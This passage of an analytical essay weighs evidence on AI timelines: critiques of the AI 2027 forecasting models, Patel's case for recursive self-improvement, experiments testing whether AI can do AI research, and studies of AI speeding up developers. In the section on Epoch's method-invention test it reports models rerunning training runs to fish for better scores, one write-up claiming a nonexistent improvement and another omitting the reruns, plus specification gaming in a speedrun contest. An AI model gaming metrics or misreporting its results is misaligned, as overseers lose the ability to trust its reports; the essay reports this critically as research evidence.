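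Two months later a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the equations and the code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most to the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent of the probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40 per cent to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. They had described this curve in words, and titotal worked out the equation:

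H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time, and α is the reduction, here 0.1. When t reaches T₀/α, which is 45 months, the bracket equals zero and the horizon becomes infinite. After that, the equation gives imaginary numbers.

The starting horizon does not affect when this happens. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a horizon at which a system can do almost nothing, the model's median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The most likely date therefore barely depends on the system's starting abilities.

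titotal accepted that the curve might still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, and looked for reasons to believe in it. One argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. He showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it pointed the other way, and Lifland agreed to remove it. Another was that going from a week-long task to a year-long one requires fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. titotal thought the opposite more likely for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

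The model also fitted the past badly. It assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and would do so increasingly. When titotal ran the equation backwards, the result implied that progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3 to 30 per cent.

The second, preferred method started from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation did not use it. Instead, the forecasters entered their own guesses for when AI would match the best human score, and for the time horizon and doubling time at that point.

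titotal had a further complaint about a graph that the team had shared widely. The model hadn't produced it. It left out the two oldest data points, which made the fit look better, and its caption said each doubling got 15 per cent easier, where the model used 10. Lifland agreed that it didn't represent the model.

The graph caused confusion in August 2025, when a commenter on tdo's thread called GPT-5's 25-minute result strong evidence against AI 2027 because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. With the published settings and an April start, the superexponential curve reaches only a little over an hour by then, not counting any speedup of research by AI, so GPT-5's result was much closer to the model's forecast than to the graph.

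titotal's most general point was that the data can't choose between curves. There were eleven data points. He fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and could hardly tell the fits apart. But one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

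### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo first answered in a comment, and the AI Futures Project later published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The poor fit to past research speed came from a bug, and fixing it pushed the median date back by nine months. Together, the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

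They also conceded that they had argued poorly for the superexponential curve and had combined the parts of the second method badly. They liked titotal's six curves and said the section on them would have suited their own blog.

They kept the superexponential curve and now thought they should have given it more weight. They offered two arguments for it. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and the time horizon can become infinite with a finite amount of computing power only if it grows faster than exponentially. The second is that the skills needed for long tasks overlap, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project can probably manage a two-thousand-year one.

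The argument from infinity is valid if such an AI will exist, which a sceptic may doubt. It also doesn't show at what horizon the curve starts to bend, which could be a week or a century. In April the team had warned that horizons might never become infinite under METR's definition, because METR grades AI on whether it completes a task, and people also fail more often at long tasks. The reply instead measures AI against people, which avoids this problem but makes METR's data a less direct test.

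Later data haven't settled whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating. METR's 3.6-month doubling time fits a steady exponential, but it also fits the AI 2027 curve, which would have averaged about 3.6 months per doubling between April 2025 and November 2026, starting slower and ending faster. The two curves would diverge clearly only over the next year or so.

The deeper disagreement is about what to do with a model this uncertain. titotal says people shouldn't base life decisions on it and should choose plans that work across a wide range of futures. The authors answer that everyone has to assume something about dates. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, is betting on what lawyers will be doing in ten years. They say a model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* supports their view, though its author had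 set the chance of the superexponential curve to roughly zero when trying out the code.

Advocates are right that refusing to estimate doesn't remove the uncertainty. But how much a model improves on intuition depends on how much of its answer comes from data, and in AI 2027 the choice of curve and endpoint mattered more than METR's measurements. Readers who saw a simulation and a graph could easily have thought the forecast rested mainly on data.

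### Forecasts that move

The team replaced the model around the end of 2025 with the AI Futures Model, and changed the milestone as well. An "automated coder" arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
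| April 2025, simpler method | Superhuman coder | – | August 2027 |
| June 2025, preferred method | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and the team issued another revision in November. The 2025 and 2026 rows aren't strictly comparable because the milestone and method changed.

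*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. METR's enlarged task set showed a faster trend, and new models continued it, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anyone can check the evidence for that revision. But he also lowered the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

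By August the team had lost some confidence in the measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, assumes the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

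The endpoint is less of a problem for this method, but the starting value is more uncertain. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if uplift starts at 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study that METR itself thinks is biased downwards. It gives autumn 2027 if uplift starts at 4, the figure Anthropic's employees reported in a survey. Lifland and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that all three methods give similar dates, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs.

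The team publishes its old numbers, names the evidence that changed them, and scores events against AI 2027's dated predictions. This partly answers an objection a sceptic might raise, that a forecast that can move by two years in either direction can never be wrong. In April 2026 the team judged that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70 to 90 per cent. Both times it was admitting that the scenario ran too fast, and a lower score would have counted more heavily against the scenario.

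The forecasts differ in how easily they could be proved wrong. Kokotajlo's August forecast puts 80 per cent of the probability between January 2027 and April 2030, so if there is no automated coder by the early 2030s, his error will be hard to excuse. Lifland's range runs from June 2027 to October 2070, and little that happens this decade could refute it. Both forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or strict regulation would leave them untested.

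### Weighing slower evidence

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also expects automated AI research, revised his AGI timeline in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025 he had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, but he suspected that much of the gain was a one-off jump with o3.

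He cut his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 per cent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45 per cent. For a model to complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time by the start of 2028, the length of task that models could complete that reliably would have to double every 96 days, and he expected it to double every 170. He thought it would then probably take more than a year to get from such a model to one that could replace research engineers, and longer still to automate the rest of the research. Steady progress on the trend gave him some reason to raise the 2033 figure, but he thought the reasons to lower it were stronger.

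The post is useful because he says in advance which observations would matter and by how much. He also identifies where he disagrees with Kokotajlo. He gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the curve would bend sharply before it reached month-long tasks, and thought Kokotajlo would say 35 per cent. A commenter asked whether he was giving too much weight to a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible.

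The commenter had a point. Extending the trend from GPT-5's horizon at 170 days per doubling gives between 15 and 16 hours by November 2026, but METR found 27 hours. The horizon actually doubled every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is much faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the 96-day doubling he thought the early date required.

Cotra revised her forecast in the opposite direction. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours came from a different set of tasks and is only loosely comparable, but her original forecast now looks more accurate than her retraction of it. Both she and Greenblatt had changed their forecasts too much in response to one model.

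### The argument that trends will simply continue

Some advocates don't use a model of this kind. One blogger, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the odds of explosive growth at about 60 per cent and argues that an intelligence explosion follows if trends continue at roughly current rates. He estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls tenfold each year while the hardware available to run it grows 2.5-fold, so the number of AI systems that companies can run grows 25-fold a year. Once one such system can do a researcher's job, the research workforce would grow at that rate too, or 95 trillion-fold over a decade.

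A constant 25-fold increase each year is very fast growth, but the growth rate isn't rising, so it doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion without the feedback loop. For the feedback loop, the blogger relies on Davidson and Houlden's model, in which the returns to research are uncertain. His claim that the trends could weaken a great deal and still matter is better supported. If running costs only halved each year, the workforce would still grow fivefold annually, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

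The blogger answers objections one by one, and is most impressed by Ord's. Ord found evidence that AI costs more per hour of human work replaced on longer tasks, and that for some models this hourly cost was approaching a person's wage. If so, the METR trend has depended partly on increases in spending that can't continue. The blogger accepts that this might delay things by a few years, but notes that the cost of any given ability has been falling fast. That is a reasonable answer for tasks AI can already do, but weaker evidence that companies can afford to keep building more capable systems.

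Elsewhere he puts the burden of proof on sceptics. When they say that AI might still need human oversight after it masters long tasks, he asks whether they are extremely confident of that. They need to be only if they put the chance of an explosion close to zero. He directs part of his case at people who do, arguing that an estimate below 10 per cent is unreasonable.

A reader asked the blogger whether he would bet money on any prediction for the years before 2028. The blogger offered to bet that the American economy would grow by at least 10 per cent in at least one of the next fifteen years. The reader thought this absurdly timid compared with a 95-trillion-fold increase in research. The blogger replied that he had used that figure only to illustrate exponential growth, and that he would probably put the chance of 10 per cent growth by 2029 below one half. The reader then pressed him to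 name the lowest odds he found plausible for such growth in 2029 and the amount he would bet at those odds.

The reader was partly unfair. Odds of 60 per cent with no date attached are compatible with a fifteen-year bet, and a year of 10 per cent growth tests the economy more than AI research. But the request for a bet led the blogger to give a time limit, which the essay had lacked. He had called an explosion plausibly imminent, and now said he wouldn't be shocked if it took about a decade. On his own figures, a wait that long would mean that the trends had broken, or that they had continued for years without AI becoming able to do a researcher's job.

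## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to research

Most of the evidence for short timelines comes from verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically. For example, it can test whether a program works or check whether a proof is valid. Research also takes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and nobody has a good automatic test for that. Sceptics therefore object that high scores and proved theorems don't show that AI can do AI research.

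There are good reasons to expect models to do worse at research than at checkable tasks. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, and an automatic checker lets them reward millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. A checker also helps after training. If a model solves a problem once in every hundred attempts, 300 attempts give it a 95 per cent chance of at least one right answer, which the checker will find. Without a checker, somebody has to read all 300 answers to look for the three or so that are right.

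The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for Epoch AI in *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. But most predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research, so they did not think progress depended on AI first having good ideas.

In the September discussion that Patel published, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said AI might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training exercise and still fail in the real world for some persistent reason. He thinks this is unlikely because skills that models learn through reinforcement learning already carry over to other tasks to some extent.

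### Patel's argument

For about a year and a half, Dwarkesh Patel had argued that models are less useful than they look because they lack basic learning abilities, such as learning on the job as a new employee does. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. His argument has four steps.

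1. AI has become superhuman at well-defined problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.
2. AI research also has checkable measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training.
3. Improvements that researchers find with these measures are general, and make models better at many other things.
4. AI that is superhuman only at AI research could therefore produce AI that is good at everything.

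The conclusion requires only that automated researchers discover how to build models that can learn on the job, even if today's models can't. Patel still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 can't edit his videos.

His evidence for the first step is hard to dispute. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. About a week after Patel's essay, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), who is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, says in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

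The second step relies mostly on a quantity called loss. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability pᵢ, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that predicts better has a lower loss. Researchers calculate the loss on "held-out" text, which they kept out of the training data so that the model can't have memorised it. Prime Intellect has tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. That loss corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. The agents' starting method takes 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim is 2,600. A computer can score every attempt without relying on anyone's opinion of the idea behind it.

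AI companies use the same measure on their largest models. OpenAI recently published it for 13 of its models, using a fixed sample of the company's code as the held-out text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

For the third step, Patel points to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers invented it to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting text in general and at generating images. Reasoning models likewise started out on school mathematics and simple coding problems and are now useful much more widely. These are good examples, but they are also the famous successes, and plenty of methods improve one benchmark and nothing else. The argument holds only if automated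 researchers find enough methods that work more generally.

The transformer is also Patel's example of the easy discoveries he expects AI to make. He reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen what attention, its central mechanism, could do. This may be right, but the important idea of 2015 is much easier to pick out today than it was then. Somebody at the time would also have needed the taste to ignore many other promising ideas.

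### Questions and proofs

Toby Ord had already questioned how much the results in mathematics show. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), he argued that proof, like calculation, is only one of several kinds of mathematical work. Computers took over calculation in the twentieth century, and mathematicians moved on to other things. If AI takes over proof, he argued, people will still have to ask the right questions and open new fields.

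Ord argues that there are too many possible questions to find the good ones by trying to prove or judge each in turn, however quickly. The statements that would fit on a single line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. If a machine working through them could prove any true statement in a microsecond, the stars would still burn out before it reached the unit distance problem, which AI solved in May. Mathematicians somehow go almost directly to the good questions. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, since there are no good benchmarks for it, and so no obvious way to reward a model for it in training.

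He also tries to measure how much of the work is in posing the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem that answers it except for one bit, the answer. But the number of missing bits is a poor measure of difficulty. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and it took 167 years to find out whether it was true.

Ord's examples of new fields are more persuasive. Nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory, and he thinks someone could have explained curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took about two thousand years to develop these ideas. No list of open problems would have led to them, because people couldn't state the problems until they had the concepts.

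Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions, so its problem-solving ability should achieve even more in a field that doesn't need them. Mathematicians mainly want to understand mathematics, and settle conjectures as a means to that, whereas AI companies mainly want models that work better. The past fifteen years of progress in deep learning have needed little new theory.

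This is a good answer to Ord's point about new fields. It answers his point about questions less well. He extends that point to science, where the difficulty is finding hypotheses worth testing. "How can we lower the loss?" is a standing question that nobody needs taste to ask, but it has too many possible answers to try them all, and each trial uses computing power. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 1,000 experiments. If it picks ideas at random and one in 10,000 works, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. If its researchers have enough taste to raise the odds to one in 500, the chance is 86 per cent. Poor judgement is less of a handicap for an AI in mathematics, where checking each attempt takes little computing power.

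Patel's argument would be stronger if small, cheap experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, but the Chicago team's results on scaling suggested that they may not.

### Choosing what to measure

On 24 November, Patel (2026) replied to some of his readers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Cindy Wu, had objected that somebody has to define a metric before anybody can improve it, and that models can raise their scores on a badly chosen metric without getting better at what it was meant to measure. She thinks that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that models can't game, and that this depends on data and training environments. In her view, Patel skips this hard part by saying that AI will automate the data too.

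Patel replies that good metrics already exist. He says that loss on held-out text is the basis of progress in pretraining (the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text), not just a proxy for it. He also suggests tests that don't depend on how a model was built, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on writing from before 1700, and how many open problems in mathematics it can solve.

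He is largely right about pretraining, but much of the later improvement doesn't show up in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. Automated researchers who looked only at pretraining loss would have seen no reason to prefer o3.

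The video-game test is a better candidate because a computer can keep score and people can keep making new games. A varied set of such tests would also be harder to exploit than any single test. But Patel had to think of these tests and decide that they mattered, which is the work Wu was talking about. Patel's reply shows that this work is possible but leaves open whether AI can do it.

On data, Patel cites his own experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two to see how much of the progress came from each. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better architectures and other changes to the model made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.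 Patel says most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can develop without expertise in any other field.

This answers part of Wu's objection. If the main source of progress were thousands of specialists writing examples by hand, automated AI researchers couldn't replace them. But an automated researcher could test filtering by training one model on each version of the data and comparing the results.

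But the same experiment complicates his claim about metrics. Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because they were varying the training data, and a model does better on text that resembles what it trained on. They used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. So loss, which Patel calls the basis of pretraining progress, could not measure the larger part of that progress. Someone had to choose the benchmarks, but they are checkable too, so this doesn't refute his argument.

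The experiment was also small, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. The experiment covered only pretraining, but Wu was also asking about the environments where models practise tasks during reinforcement learning.

### Everyday work

Another reader, Jim, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim said he had such a job himself, and that his experience did not match what Patel described.

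Patel mostly agrees with him. He says it is naive to think a model like GPT-6 could do all office work. He puts information technology at about 1 per cent of the economy, with well-defined coding tasks a small part of that. He expects AI research to go first because it has so many checkable measures, and other work to follow once automated researchers have built better models.

That would be enough if Jim had claimed only that AI can't yet do most jobs. But his experience is also evidence that models with very high scores can disappoint people who use them at work, and AI research is a kind of work. Epoch AI found something similar when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from its staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

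Results on paid freelance work have changed much faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measured how often an agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

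Advocates have a good case that this undermines the sceptics' objection. Judging a freelancer's work isn't like running a program's tests, so a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to explain if models improve only where a computer can mark the answers. A sceptic can point out that Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly three projects in five. More importantly for AI research, a freelance client has already decided what is worth making, so the index shows models getting much better at carrying out a brief without testing whether they could write a good one.

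### Asking models to invent a method

*The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) summarises the case for imminent self-improvement, including the condition that AI must move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones. Several groups have tested this directly by asking models to do AI research.

The easiest version gives the model a score to improve and lets it try many ideas. In January, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that an automated search had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes with the standard method to 19.7. In a second task, it found a method of improving models after pretraining that scored 69.4 per cent, against 48 for the baseline. But the models tended to run out of good ideas early. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to have better ideas, its average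 idea improved but its best ones didn't, because it settled on simple changes.

Later models have gone somewhat further. In a contest to train an image-recognition system as quickly as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable added new ideas to a more advanced solution. It also reports that Fable was the best at gaming the task, satisfying the wording of the instructions while defeating their purpose.

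*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder problem that Epoch AI set in October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new training method. Owen and Bye compared the improvement with that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

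On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from changes outside the task. With both taken into account, the figure was 15 per cent, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Both models also reran almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly from run to run, the best of ten will average about one and a half standard deviations above the true level. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

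This result is more awkward for Patel than failure on a vaguer task would have been. Epoch's task had a checkable score, so by his argument it was the kind of research where AI should do well. Instead, the models made little legitimate progress on the metric and partly gamed it, as Wu had warned.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but it didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. A shortage of good ideas can't explain these failures, because the models already had the idea and still had trouble making it work.

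Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but they call progress exceptionally fast and say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. An advocate can also object that the comparison is with SDPO, a method that worked and that Epoch picked after the fact. Many human teams try to invent training methods and fail, and nobody knows how often a good team with the same budget would have matched SDPO. Giving several human teams the same task would show how low 15 per cent is by human standards.

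### Asking models to write a paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score altogether. They took the central questions of two good papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data differs from the data it was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate computing time to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference.

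They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Before the experiment, the median guess among twelve of the collaborators was a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but it ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of its technical problems without help.

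The agents' first ideas weren't bad either. Both sets of authors said that the agents had started with hypotheses much like their own. The agents then tested these on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed itself after five. It tended to try its most ambitious idea first, so hasty rejections left it with the weakest one. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

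So "research taste" may be too broad a term for what these agents lacked. They could find a promising question, at least when someone had given them the general problem, but they were much worse at telling whether a bad result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the complaints that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again.

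Kirgis and colleagues see a possible route to fast progress. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, judging research becomes a verifiable task, and companies can use the reviewer's verdicts as a reward to train models to do better research. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

The experiment is limited by its tiny sample of two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that a poor choice of model or software caused them. Both models are now out of date, and the team plans to test newer ones.

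A larger test in October supported the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine leading agents published scientific papers, with their code and data, and had them write follow-up studies in directions that scientists had chosen. None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions for success. Since the agents didn't choose the directions, poor taste in research questions can't have been their only problem.

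### Whether AI can judge research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement separately from execution. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 70 per cent. So the best model may or may not have judged proposals better than chance, but it was probably worse than people. Even people agreed with the verdicts only about three-quarters of the time, so such judgements would be hard to use as a reward in training.

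Advocates usually answer a poor result by saying that the next models will do better. They have been right on most tests, but so far not on TASTE. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Over the same months, models had gone from proving well-chosen conjectures to solving Millennium Prize problems, so the judgement TASTE tests doesn't seem to improve automatically with mathematical ability.

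Patel could accept all of this and still be right, if AI companies can make most of their progress by improving well-defined scores and need little taste to do it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of leading companies' work is of that kind and how much is open-ended. Epoch's result suggests that a well-defined score isn't always enough. But it comes from one training method and a budget of a few thousand dollars, and the companies can afford to try vastly more ideas.

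## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies use AI in research alongside their own staff, and sceptics ask whether this has sped up the work. If AI helped to build better AI, and the better AI then helped more, progress would be accelerating. Naam argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of this acceleration. If he was right, the self-improvement loop either hadn't started or was too weak to matter.

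Advocates can argue more strongly that AI is already speeding up AI research than that it will do so later, when it does more of the work, because nobody can check the later speed-up in advance. Many people who work with AI say from experience that the speed-up has begun, but a 2025 experiment gives good reason not to rely on their impressions.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that job. The programmers did 246 jobs,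 which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

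The slowdown doesn't prove much about AI companies in 2026. These developers knew their projects very well, fewer than half had used Cursor before, and the models are long out of date. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would do no better. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more important. Someone who does a job with AI can't see how long it would have taken without it, so even honest and experienced people can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

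METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers were now 18 per cent faster with AI, and that 47 new recruits were 4 per cent faster. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because the people who gained most from AI were avoiding the study. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

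This reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that the tools had improved. But the developers in the first trial also thought the tools were helping them, when in fact the tools were slowing them down.

Later in the spring, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. Someone who builds an unimportant chart in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed but perhaps very little value. The median worker reported being three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The median worker also reported a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work, so both results could be right. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

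### What the companies report

In a March 2026 Slack poll of about 130 Anthropic staff, the median estimate was that AI had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. By October the average answer in Anthropic's polls, where people voted with emoji, had risen to about twelve times.

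Counting code avoids the problem of people misjudging their own speed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what this might mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model,

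gain in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent on coding. The answer hardly changes if code substitutes for other work better or worse than this model assumes.

The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs, and METR's first trial suggests developers add between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they can use it. Correcting for this with a figure from the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. People also ask AI for code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says some of his colleagues disagree.

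In the OpenAI figures that Naam cited, token use per researcher grew far faster than the number of experiments, which illustrates the problem with counting activity. Merged code is a better measure than tokens, but it is still an input to research.

A real gain in researchers' output speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which, if compute is unchanged, the speed-up of research equals the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55. By this formula, if researchers get 2.8 times as much done, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and to double its pace they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done.

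By the same formula, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would make research 2.1 times as fast. But in April Anthropic stated that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's progress. Either the staff overestimated their gains or the formula overstates the speedup, and the 2025 trial makes the first explanation easy to believe.

### Measuring the pace of progress

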